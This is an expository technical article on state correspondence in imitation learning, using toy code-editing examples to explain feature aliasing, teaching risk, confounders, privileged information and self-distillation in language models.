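# State correspondence in imitation learning: when expert and learner describe code with different features

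## Demonstrations, states and features: what has to correspond

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from records of another agent that already has it. The agent being imitated is called the *expert*, which may be a person, a program or another trained model, and the agent in training is called the *learner*. The approach suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify. Engineers have used it for driving, controlling robots, playing video games, making medical treatment decisions and generating text.

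An expert and a learner often receive different information about the same situation. For example, a programmer may reject code because it failed a test, while a learner imitating that decision sees only the code's text. *State correspondence* is the matching between the two kinds of information that would let the learner reproduce the expert's decisions. The difficulty of finding this matching has no settled name. Roboticists call it the correspondence problem, while other researchers write about worldview mismatch or heterogeneous observations.

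Most work in the field starts from the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decision making. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A reward function scores what happens, though in imitation learning the learner usually has no access to it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state as the agent perceives it. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the expert's actions in them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the learner's task as approximating the expert's policy from a data set of its behaviour, which in the simplest case is a list of state-action pairs (s_i, a_i). The list contains the action the expert chose in each state, but not how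 close the alternatives came or which aspects of the state mattered.

### A state and its descriptions

ALVINN, a self-driving project at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, shows why it is useful to separate the state from its description. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, report that its neural network took a 30 by 32 image as input, had a single hidden layer of five units, and steered a vehicle across North America. The network received only the 960 numbers in that image, while the state of the road at any moment also included the traffic behind, the grip of the tyres and the route the human driver had in mind.

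A *feature map* is the function that turns a state into the description an agent receives. The expert's feature map is φ_E and the learner's is φ_L. In state s, an expert with policy π_E takes the action π_E(φ_E(s)), and the learner has to choose the same action from φ_L(s). Standard treatments use a single φ for both agents, so their notation does not show the problem. Osa and colleagues advise choosing features that are rich enough for the task but do not make learning needlessly hard. φ_L can fail on either count, by omitting what the expert used or by including so much other detail that it is hard to find.

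A state correspondence is a set of pairs, each made of one expert description and one learner description, such that the two members of a pair call for the same action. For an expert that always acts the same way on the same description, a correspondence that covers every state exists exactly when the following holds for all states s and s′:

if φ_L(s) = φ_L(s′), then π_E(φ_E(s)) = π_E(φ_E(s′)).

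In words, whenever two states look alike to the learner, the expert must act the same way in both. The learner therefore has to reconstruct only the differences that change the expert's action, not everything the expert perceived. The condition guarantees that a suitable matching exists, but the learner must still find it from a limited number of demonstrations.

### What the main methods match

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the description as input and the expert's action as label. With the common logarithmic loss, training looks for the policy π that maximises

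Σ_i log π(a_i | φ_L(s_i)),

the total log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. ALVINN worked this way. The familiar weakness of the method is covariate shift: a small error takes the learner into a state that no demonstration covers, it errs again there, and the errors compound. State mismatch is a separate trouble, since it can make the learner wrong about the very states that the demonstrations do cover.

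*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. For highway driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The *feature expectations* of a policy,

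μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)],

add up the features that the policy encounters over time, with a factor γ below 1 that discounts later steps. The expected total reward of a policy is then w · μ(π), so the learner can do well without ever identifying w. If its feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its reward lies within ε of the expert's too, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. This is *feature matching*, and its guarantee extends only as far as the features do. When the true reward has a component that the features cannot express, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest value of that component.

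Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did away with the hand-picked reward features. Their method, known as GAIL, trains a classifier D, the discriminator, to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and at the same time trains the policy to make the two indistinguishable. Training adjusts D to increase, and the policy π to decrease, the expression

E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

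Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and λ sets the weight of that term. With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of state-action pairs, up to a constant. Ignoring the entropy term, a policy therefore minimises the objective when it visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert. On most of the harder simulated-robot tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, whereas two feature-matching baselines did worse than random action on one of them, a walking task called Ant. Ho and Ermon attribute the general weakness of such baselines to their restricted features, because matching the features need not reproduce the expert's behaviour if no weighting of them accounts for it.

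Changing the imitation algorithm does not remove the need for a state correspondence. GAIL lifts the restriction on the reward, but its discriminator D still receives each state through some description. If the expert's pairs were encoded with φ_E and the learner's with φ_L, D could separate them by format alone, and its output would not help the policy learn how to act. Behavioural cloning's failure is harder to notice, because it fits a policy to whatever φ_L supplies.

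### From unlike bodies to unlike descriptions

The correspondence problem in imitation was first studied as a problem of matching different bodies. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn trace their algebraic treatment of it to their 1998 workshop paper on mapping between dissimilar bodies. One of their examples is Louis Herman's experiments, in which dolphins imitated human trainers. When a trainer lifted her legs out of the water, the dolphin raised its tail. Even two people can match movements in more than one way. Someone facing a demonstrator who raises her left arm can raise their own left arm, or their right arm as in a mirror.

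Their informal statement of the problem asks an imitator to start from a corresponding state and find actions of its own that lead through corresponding subgoals. The formal version applies to animals, robots and software alike. One agent has a set of states X and the other a set Y. A relation Φ says which states correspond, and a relation Ψ says which sequences of actions correspond. Sequences are necessary because one action of the demonstrator may take the imitator several. The two relations must satisfy one condition:

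if x corresponds to y, and action sequence s corresponds to t, then the state reached from x by s corresponds to the state reached from y by t.

Neither relation has to be one-to-one or complete. For example, a robot can copy an arm wave even if nothing specifies how its legs correspond to the demonstrator's, or if it has no legs.

A relation that pairs every state in X with every state in Y satisfies the condition trivially, but it is useless. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn accept that many correspondences will usually exist between two agents, and choosing among them requires an error measure that someone has to supply. A measure that compares only actions leads to mimicry, as when a learner reproduces a programmer's edits keystroke by keystroke. A measure that compares only the states reached leads to what psychologists call emulation, as when a learner arrives at the same finished program by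 its own route. Under the definition of state correspondence given earlier, which is one choice among many, two descriptions match when they call for the same action.

Robotics still has to deal with both relations at once. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, describe the problem as mapping actions, states and effects between agents with different bodies. Le, Pompetzki and colleagues, in *Kinematics Correspondence As Inexact Graph Matching*, represent each body as a graph of joints and links and search for the best assignment of one body's joints to the other's. Using recordings of human motion, they got a humanoid robot to walk for about ten seconds.

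Other researchers have studied differences in actions separately from differences in states. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) assumes that expert and learner share a state space but may have different actions, and trains the learner from sequences of the expert's states alone. Price and Boutilier, in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, also assume that the states are already matched. In one experiment, an expert crosses a 10-by-10 grid with moves north, south, east and west, while the learners can move only north, south, north-east and south-west. A learner that checked whether it could duplicate each of the expert's moves soon reached the best attainable rate of reward, while one that skipped the check kept attempting impossible moves and never reached that rate.

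Mismatch of states is the converse case. Both agents can take the same actions, and the difficulty is knowing when to take them. Work on code often has this form, since a person and a program can both edit or submit a file. But a gap in actions can also cause a gap in descriptions, because an agent that cannot run tests will lack their results.

### Less, more, or the same in another form

The expert's and the learner's descriptions of a state can differ in three basic ways.

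**The learner sees less.** φ_L(s) is a function of φ_E(s) that merges some descriptions the expert distinguishes. Osa and colleagues note that a person demonstrating a manipulation task usually has much richer sensory information than the robot. In their example, a demonstrator moves around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss, and the robot learns the detour and repeats it even when nothing is in the way. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) calls this problem "worldview mismatch" and measures the damage by "teaching risk", which quantifies how much of the true reward lies in features the learner cannot see.

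**The learner sees more.** Here φ_E(s) is a function of φ_L(s), and the learner can distinguish states that look the same to the expert. For example, a robot may record positions more precisely and more often than its human teacher can perceive them. The record contains everything the expert acted on, so a correct policy exists, but the learner must find out which part of the record the expert used. Seeing less can also lead the expert to give a poor demonstration. Osa and colleagues mention teachers who guide a robot's arm by hand and choose a poor grasp because they do not see what the robot observes.

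**The learner receives the same information in another form.** *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly* (Cai, Ding and colleagues, 2021) studies this case, which it calls heterogeneous observations. It assumes that each feature map is one-to-one, so no two states share a description in either the expert's features or the learner's. Every expert policy then has exactly one counterpart for the learner, which translates the learner's description back into the state, translates the state into the expert's description, and takes the expert's action. But neither translation is known. In the paper's video-game experiments, the expert plays from the screen and the learner plays from the contents of the console's memory.

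The other illustration is a doctor who decides from CT and MRI scans while the learner must work from cheaper devices. This fits the one-to-one assumption less well, because the learner would probably lose some of the information in the scans as well as receive the rest in a new form. Cases that combine lost information with a change of form are likely to be common. A programmer may have watched a program crash, which the learner did not see, while the learner has the full text of a file that the programmer only skimmed, so neither description is a function of the other.

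### What a state is when the work is on code

For work on code, the state is the program together with whatever else bears on the decision, because the source text alone does not settle what to do with it. The right decision depends on what the programmer meant the program to do. It can also depend on which tests the program passes and on its profile, a record of where it spends time and memory. If two people have the same ten lines but want different results, one should keep the lines while the other should rewrite them. Osa and colleagues allow for something like this in their general notation, which includes both the changing state and a *context*, information about the task that typically stays fixed while the agent works. A specification can be treated as part of that context.

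For example, suppose the specification asks for code that turns an integer x into 2x + 2. In the programs below, `x += 1` adds 1 to x and `x *= 2` doubles it. The expert has run tests, including one with x = 3, where the correct result is 8. It submits programs that pass and edits programs that fail.

| Program | Source text | Result for x = 3 | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | `; x += 1 ; x *= 2 ;` | 8 | submit |
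| Q | `; x *= 2 ; x += 1 ;` | 7 | edit |
| R | `; x *= 2 ; x += 2 ;` | 8 | submit |

P and Q contain the same two statements in opposite order. R differs from Q in one number. P and R have different text but are *functionally equivalent*, meaning they give the same output for every input. If the specification had been 2x + 1 for the same three programs, the same expert would have submitted Q and edited P and R.

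The expert's description φ_E in this example is the test result, pass or fail. A program consisting of `; x += 5 ;` also turns 3 into 8, so an expert that relied on this one test would wrongly submit it. The learner's description φ_L comes from the source text. For programs this small, the text and the specification determine the test result. A learner with the complete text therefore lacks no information, but it has to infer the result that the expert observes directly. A learner that receives only a summary of the text, such as word counts or a learned vector, may lack the information needed to infer the result, depending on what the summary preserves.

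In the example, a state correspondence pairs "pass" with the learner's descriptions of P and R, and "fail" with the learner's description of Q. The learner's features must distinguish Q from P and R, but they don't have to distinguish P from R.

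## What happens when the learner's features omit what the expert used

*Aliasing* occurs when two states that need different actions have the same description. This happens to programs P and Q if the learner uses a *bag-of-words* description, which records how often each token occurs and ignores the order. P and Q have the same two statements in opposite order, so their counts are identical. The expert submits P but edits Q, so the learner gets one input with two contradictory labels.

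### The best a cloning learner can do

Let z stand for a description that the learner receives, p(z) for how often it occurs in the demonstrations, and p(a | z) for the share of those occurrences in which the expert takes action a. Several states may lie behind z, so this share is an average over them:

p(a | z) = Σ_s p(s | z) π_E(a | φ_E(s)),

where the sum runs over the states with φ_L(s) = z. Behavioural cloning can set the learner's action probabilities separately for each z. With the logarithmic loss, the average loss at z is

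−Σ_a p(a | z) log π(a | z) = H(p(· | z)) + KL(p(· | z) ‖ π(· | z)).

The entropy H does not depend on the learner. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the expert's frequencies, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The best cloning learner therefore outputs the expert's action frequencies, averaged over all states that share a description. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and call it "policy averaging".

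A learner that has to commit to one action does best by choosing the most frequent one. It then errs at z with probability 1 − max_a p(a | z), and its overall error rate is

Σ_z p(z) (1 − max_a p(a | z)).

The error floor is the lowest error rate a learner can reach with its features. Suppose P, Q and R are equally common. R has two 2s and no 1, so it has its own description and causes no errors. P and Q share a description that occurs two thirds of the time, and the expert takes each action in half of those cases. The floor is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. A learner that samples its actions from the averaged frequencies can do worse than the floor. If the expert submits in 90 per cent of the states that share a description, a learner that always submits errs 10 per cent of the time in those states, while one that samples errs 18 per cent of the time.

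If the expert always acts the same way on the same description, the floor is zero exactly when a state correspondence covers every state that occurs. If the expert acts partly at random, some of the floor comes from that randomness, and adding features would not remove that part.

More demonstrations do not lower the floor. They make the estimate of p(a | z) more precise, and for P and Q that estimate approaches one half. A larger network does not help either, because any function of the word counts gives the same output for both programs.

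Changing the mix of programs changes the lowest possible disagreement rate, though not always in a useful way. If Q made up 10 per cent of the demonstrations and P and R 45 per cent each, that rate would be only 10 per cent, but the learner would reach it by submitting everything, including every faulty program. High agreement with an expert is therefore weak evidence that the learner can tell faulty programs from correct ones.

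### Teaching risk

The error floor counts wrong actions but doesn't measure how much reward they lose. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla bound this loss in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, for a different kind of learner that matches feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The true reward is R(s) = w\* · φ(s), where the weight vector w\* has length 1. The expert knows φ(s), but the learner receives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may select a few features or combine several into one number. The learner's policy can still depend on the full state, but A limits what the learner can see of what a demonstration achieved.

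The kernel of A is the set of vectors v with Av = 0, in other words the changes in the features that the learner cannot detect. Teaching risk is the most that such a change, of length at most 1, can add to the reward:

ρ(A; w\*) = max { w\* · v : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }.

Geometrically, the risk is the length of the projection of w\* onto the kernel. It is 0 when the reward doesn't depend on anything the learner misses, and 1 when the reward depends only on what the learner misses.

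Suppose the reward weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the learner sees only the first feature, so A = (1 0). The kernel of A consists of the vectors (0, v₂), and the projection of the weights onto it is (0, 0.8), so the risk is 0.8. If the learner saw only the second feature, the risk would be 0.6. If it saw only the single number 0.6φ₁ + 0.8φ₂, the risk would be 0, even though it would see neither feature individually.

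Theorem 1 of the paper turns the risk into a guarantee. Suppose the learner imitates well by its own measure, so that ‖A(μ(π_E) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε, where μ(π) again denotes the feature expectations of a policy. Then the difference in true reward satisfies

|w\* · (μ(π_E) − μ(π_L))| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · diam μ(Π).

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector perpendicular to its kernel, and diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The proof splits the difference between expert and learner into detectable and undetectable parts. The detectable part has length below ε/σ(A), and since w\* has length 1, it changes the reward by no more than that. The undetectable part has length at most diam μ(Π) and changes the reward by at most ρ per unit of length.

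Better imitation reduces ε but does not change the second term. In the example with weights (0.6, 0.8), suppose the expert's feature expectations are (3, 5) and the learner finds a policy with (3, 0). The learner matches the visible feature perfectly but earns 1.8, while the expert earns 5.8. The gap of 4 equals the teaching risk of 0.8 times the undetected distance of 5. Unlike the error floor, the theorem's bound is an upper limit on the loss, so a learner with a high teaching risk may still happen to choose a good policy.

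### When an optimal demonstration is the worse lesson

High risk can change which demonstration an expert should give. Haug and colleagues give an example with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and moves left or right at every step. Each cell has its own feature, but the learner sees only the middle cell's feature. That cell's reward is 0, so the whole weight vector lies in the kernel and the risk is 1.

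The optimal policy heads right and then alternates between the two rightmost cells, while its mirror image does the same on the left. Both policies visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner that matches feature expectations cannot distinguish them. In the long run, the optimal policy earns 0.75 per step and its mirror image earns −0.75.

A more modest expert could go to the middle cell and then alternate between it and its right-hand neighbour, earning 0.25 per step. The learner might again adopt the mirror image, but it would now lose only 0.25 per step. The modest demonstration keeps returning to the one cell the learner can see, so the learner stays near that cell too.

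This advantage exists only in the worst case. A learner that chose between mirror images by coin toss would average zero after either demonstration. The expert also has to know what the learner cannot see, and a programmer whose commits later become training data is unlikely to know that.

Two further results concern how the expert's behaviour looks through the learner's features. If the risk is above 0, Proposition 1 holds that a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner could express (apart from a reward of zero everywhere). The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. That is an idealisation, since finite decision processes produce sets with corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many rewards at once. Theorem 2 limits the problem. For at least one reward that the learner can express, the optimal policy falls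 short of the best by no more than

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The last factor is about 0.1 at a risk of 0.1 and 1.33 at a risk of 0.8, and it grows without limit as the risk approaches 1.

In experiments on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random matrices with 1 to 100 rows. The learners' performance varied less as the risk fell, but many did well even at fairly high risk, so Theorem 1 is conservative. Performance was also better when future rewards were discounted less, because a learner then needs to know of only one rewarding region, even a distant one.

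### Inferring the hidden feature from history

A learner that acts over many steps can add its past observations and actions to its description of each state. Suppose the specification is either 2x + 2 or 2x + 1, and only the expert knows which. A learner that tries P and sees it fail a test can infer that the specification is 2x + 1, so it can now distinguish states that looked alike at the first step.

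*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the expert sees a context that the learner does not, and that context is fixed throughout each episode. If observations eventually reveal the context and the learner can recover from early mistakes, its average reward can approach the expert's over a long episode. History is much less useful when the hidden factor keeps changing and each value leaves a trace for only one step. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers a driver who responds to car horns, which a purely visual data set does not contain. It gives an algorithm that uses a causal diagram to determine whether imitation over several actions is possible.

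Even when history is informative, a cloning learner can misread it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model of the demonstrations learns that the opened box contains the prize. The learner doesn't know where the prize is and opens box 1 at random. If it treats this action as one of the expert's, it concludes with probability 1 that the prize is in box 1. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about the boxes.

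The hidden location of the prize is a *confounder*, a common cause of the expert's action and its outcome. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion. To correct it, they treat the learner's own actions as interventions, so that it learns from the effects of an action but not from having chosen it. The delusion does not arise if the learner observes the confounder directly, and it matters less if the observations are rich enough to reveal the task.

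In a contextual problem the mistake comes down to one extra factor. Let c be the hidden context and T the probability of the next observed state. A learner that attributes its past actions to the expert computes

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) Π_i π_E(a_i | c, s_i) T(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c),

when it should leave out π_E and compute

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) Π_i T(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c).

Swamy and colleagues compare the two rules on a slot machine with five arms, one of them correct. The expert knows the correct arm but sometimes errs, and the feedback after each pull is sometimes wrong. Suppose the expert errs 10 per cent of the time and the feedback is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The learner pulls arm 1 at random and gets negative feedback. Under the correct rule, the probability that arm 1 is correct drops from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. Under the mistaken rule, it rises to about 69 per cent,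 because an expert would rarely have pulled arm 1 unless it was correct. Each further failure on arm 1 then multiplies the odds of arm 1 relative to any other arm by nine under the mistaken rule, so the learner keeps pulling arm 1 and grows more certain that it is correct.

With feedback that errs only 1 per cent of the time, each failure instead cuts the odds to about 36 per cent of their previous value, and the learner moves on. This fits the sharp transitions Swamy and colleagues found, where a small change in either error rate decided whether cloning matched the expert after 2,000 steps. When cloning did not match the expert, it succeeded about one time in five, no better than chance. The learner that used the correct rule matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information.

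The same paper tests simulated running robots with a hidden target speed. Giving behavioural cloning the last five time steps made it worse on average. DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act and then asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, showed no such sharp decline. This is consistent with the paper's theory. For methods that train on the learner's own trajectories, the bound on the average long-run loss depends on the error that remains late in the episode. For cloning, the bound adds up the errors from the start. The paper constructs problems in which this worse bound is tight, so a cloning learner's first mistakes can raise its loss for the rest of the episode, even if its measured error on the expert's trajectories falls to zero.

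### Hidden causes that the expert does not see either

Some hidden influences affect the recorded actions without the expert's knowledge. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline tickets. Experts set profit margins with knowledge of seasonal demand and events, which the data set lacks. Fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the experts at the time, also move the final prices. The recorded action is then

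a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + n_t,

where u_t is what the expert knows and the learner does not, and n_t is noise that neither observes. The best policy based on the history h_t is the conditional expectation E[π_E(s_t, u_t) | h_t], the averaging result again with history as the description. Cloning from histories does not reach it. It learns that expectation plus E[n_t | h_t], and the second term need not be zero, because earlier noise has already influenced the recorded states and actions.

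Shao and colleagues assume that noise more than k steps apart is independent, and they use the older part of the history to separate the expert's intentions from the noise. Their bound on the loss grows as T²(δ + ε) over an episode of T steps. Better training can reduce the training error ε, but δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history.

In the paper's ticket-pricing simulation, cloning did about as badly as a random policy, with or without history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the private knowledge did better, and one that handled both did best. The gap between these two methods nearly disappeared when the noise persisted for 20 steps, because a history that old contains little information about current demand. The method also needs the noise to be additive, which the paper describes as unlikely in fields such as healthcare.

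### The imitation gap

*Privileged information* is information available to the expert or during training but not to the learner when it acts. Engineers often supply it on purpose. A simulator can give an expert the exact position of every obstacle, which makes the expert easy to train, and a learner with only a camera can then imitate the expert. Weihs and colleagues use the term *imitation gap* for the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's.

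The poisoned doors example shows how much reward a learner can lose when its features omit what the expert used. An agent faces four doors. The first requires a long unknown code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every episode. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The cloning learner averages the expert's choices, so it opens one of the three at random and earns −2/3 on average. Without the expert's knowledge, the best policy is to learn the code and open the first door. The demonstrations never show this because the expert has no reason to do it.

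The problem also affects actions whose only purpose is to gather information. In a second example, the goal lies at one end of a corridor and the agent starts in the middle, able to see only nearby cells. A sensible agent walks in one direction until it can see the end, and turns round if the goal is not there. An expert that knows the goal's location goes left in half the runs and right in the other half, so the averaged policy picks a direction at random at every step. If each end comes into view 19 steps from the start, the random walker needs 361 steps on average to see one, compared with 19 for the sensible agent.

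Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with experts and learners that could see different distances. Learners did nearly as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther. But the learners with the largest gap between their range and the expert's did not consistently do worst.

The learner can succeed if it can work out what the expert knew. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure this using the learner's belief b, the probabilities of the hidden states given everything it has observed. The *decodability error* at a step is the average of 1 − max_s b(s). This has the same form as the error floor, with hidden states in place of actions. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a learner that draws a state from b and does what the expert would do there loses at most twice the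 sum of these errors over the episode. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the learner doesn't need to distinguish states that call for the same action. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that imitating a privileged expert is efficient under a related condition, roughly that the previous state, the action and the new observation together determine the current state.

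On simulated walking and running tasks, Song and colleagues found that imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors. As in the row of five cells, the best performer was not always the best expert to imitate. They found that an expert trained with extra motor noise could be better to imitate than one trained for the actual task.

### Changing the expert instead of the learner

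If the expert is a program still being trained, its designers can keep it from relying on features the learner lacks. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, divide each agent's observation into a part common to both and a private part. They train two encoders to give similar vectors to the expert's and the learner's views of the same moment, and dissimilar vectors to views of different moments. The expert then learns its task from these vectors alone, and this training cannot reintroduce the private information because it does not change the encoders.

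The experiments used two simulated tasks. In TunnelVision, the expert sees all eight neighbouring cells, while the learner sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see others. In CollectHealth, the expert knows where the boxes in a room are, while the learner has a forward-facing camera. The comparison includes SITT, an earlier method that penalises the expert for entering states where the learner cannot match its actions. Success rates were as follows.

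| Method | TunnelVision: expert | TunnelVision: learner | CollectHealth: expert | CollectHealth: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| SITT | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Shared vectors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The ordinary expert never needs to turn its head, so it never shows the learner how to look. An expert restricted to the shared vectors has to turn, and the learner can copy that. The method suits both tasks because the learner can find the missing information by looking. It also requires paired observations and an expert that its designers can retrain, so it cannot be used with a fixed archive of a human programmer's decisions.

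A version of this problem now arises in on-policy self-distillation, a way of training language models in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt, such as the solution. The student writes an answer, the teacher scores every token, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. Robert and Qader (2026) review this work in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct that information when it acts. In one comparison they cite, a student whose teacher saw the final answer scored 59.5 on the exam benchmark C-Eval, compared with 63.0 with no privileged information and 71.3 with step-by-step hints. They also cite relative losses of up to 17 per cent for models that reason at length before answering.

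This is partly because a teacher that knows the answer, like the expert that never looks round, does not hesitate or reconsider, and a student that imitates it may stop doing so too. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that with more detailed privileged text, a reasoning model expressed uncertainty or changed direction at fewer points in its output. Models tuned to follow instructions changed little. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) likewise found that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty.

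Privileged information does not always harm the student. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the informed teacher and the uninformed student together in one model, and transfers the behaviour of stronger agents when only their actions are available. For code, Robert and Qader cite a method that shows the teacher the error messages from running the student's program. A student trained this way solved 48.8 per cent of the problems on the benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2 per cent for one trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method. This result fits Robert and Qader's criterion, because a capable student can learn to predict the failure from the problem and the program.

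### What labels, rewards and sensors can repair

**Interactive expert labels** repair errors that come from the learner's own behaviour. When the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, the learner learns that its past actions are poor evidence of the hidden context. Labels don't help with states that remain aliased. The expert will label P "submit" and Q "edit", but the learner represents both with the same word counts. An expert that already knows where the goal is will also never label "look around" as the right action. Shao and colleagues also object that in many fields no expert is available to provide labels.

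Reward feedback can teach a learner actions that the expert never takes. Suppose the reward is 1 for submitting a correct program, −4 for submitting a faulty one, and 0 for editing. A cloning learner that submits half the time when it sees the shared description of P and Q averages −0.75. A learner that responds to reward will learn to always edit, which averages 0. If it can also run the tests, for a reward of −0.1, and submit only programs that pass, it averages 0.4. The expert never demonstrates running the tests because it already has the results. Reward alone still does not let the learner tell P from Q, and the learner has to discover the useful action by trial and error.

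ADVISOR, a method from Weihs and colleagues, combines imitation with reward. It trains an auxiliary policy by imitation only and measures that policy's distance d(s) from the expert in each state. It gives imitation the weight e^(−αd(s)), where α controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows, and gives reward the rest. The learner therefore copies the expert where it can and explores elsewhere. On the poisoned doors, imitation methods scored −0.59 at best, reinforcement learning 0 and ADVISOR 1. When navigating to a given point in realistic 3D homes, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 for reinforcement learning and 76.7 for imitation. When searching for a type of object, plain reinforcement learning did slightly better than ADVISOR, at 31.6 per cent compared with 29.9. ADVISOR needs a reward function, and imitation learning is often used to avoid needing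 one.

**Added sensors** are the only one of these repairs that lowers the error floor. One extra feature recording whether `+=` or `*=` comes first would separate P from Q and bring the floor for the three programs to zero. Program length would not separate them, because P and Q are equally long. Similarly, adding a row to the matrix A never raises the teaching risk, but it lowers the risk only if the row reveals a previously hidden part of the reward. Haug and colleagues also propose a way to choose which features to teach.

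A lower floor does not guarantee a better learner, because the floor describes predictions on the expert's own trajectories with unlimited data. In the experiments with running robots, adding the last five time steps as input made the cloning learner worse.

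## What happens when features carry information the task does not need

Extra information can hurt a learner, as it did with the running robots, and two properties of a description help explain how. A description is *sufficient* if adding any other fact about the state would not improve the learner's prediction of the expert's action. A sufficient description is *minimal* if it contains only the information needed for that prediction, so it can be worked out from any other sufficient description. Every sufficient description allows the same minimum error as the full state, but surplus information can make that minimum harder to reach.

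### Measuring the surplus in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a quantity X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has 0. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z),

where H(A | Z) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once Z is known.

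Let Z be the learner's description and A the expert's action. If a state always produces the same description, H(Z) is the information the description carries about the state, and I(Z; A) is the part that predicts the action. The surplus is H(Z) − I(Z; A).

Suppose again that P, Q and R are equally likely. The expert submits two of the three, so H(A) is 0.918 bits. Bag-of-words gives P and Q one description and R another, so H(Z) is also 0.918 bits. But the learner sees the shared description two thirds of the time, and then has one bit of uncertainty about the action. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits, so only 0.252 of the description's 0.918 bits predict the action (subtracting before rounding).

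Counts of trigrams (three consecutive tokens) distinguish all three programs. For example, P contains `1 ; x` where Q contains `2 ; x`. A third possible description is the program's functional class, the set of programs that compute the same function.

| Description | Programs it groups together | Total bits | Bits that predict the action | Surplus bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | P and Q | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
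| Trigram counts | none | 1.585 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| Functional class | P and R | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

Trigram counts are sufficient, but they also separate P from R, which the expert treats alike. Bag-of-words also separates P from R, and it loses most of the information the task needs. A smaller description can therefore discard useful information while keeping information the task doesn't need.

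The functional class has no surplus here only because there is just one faulty program. Suppose we add a fourth equally likely program, `; x += 3 ;`, which turns 3 into 6. It needs editing, as Q does, but computes a different function. The functional class now carries 1.5 bits, of which only 1 predicts the action.

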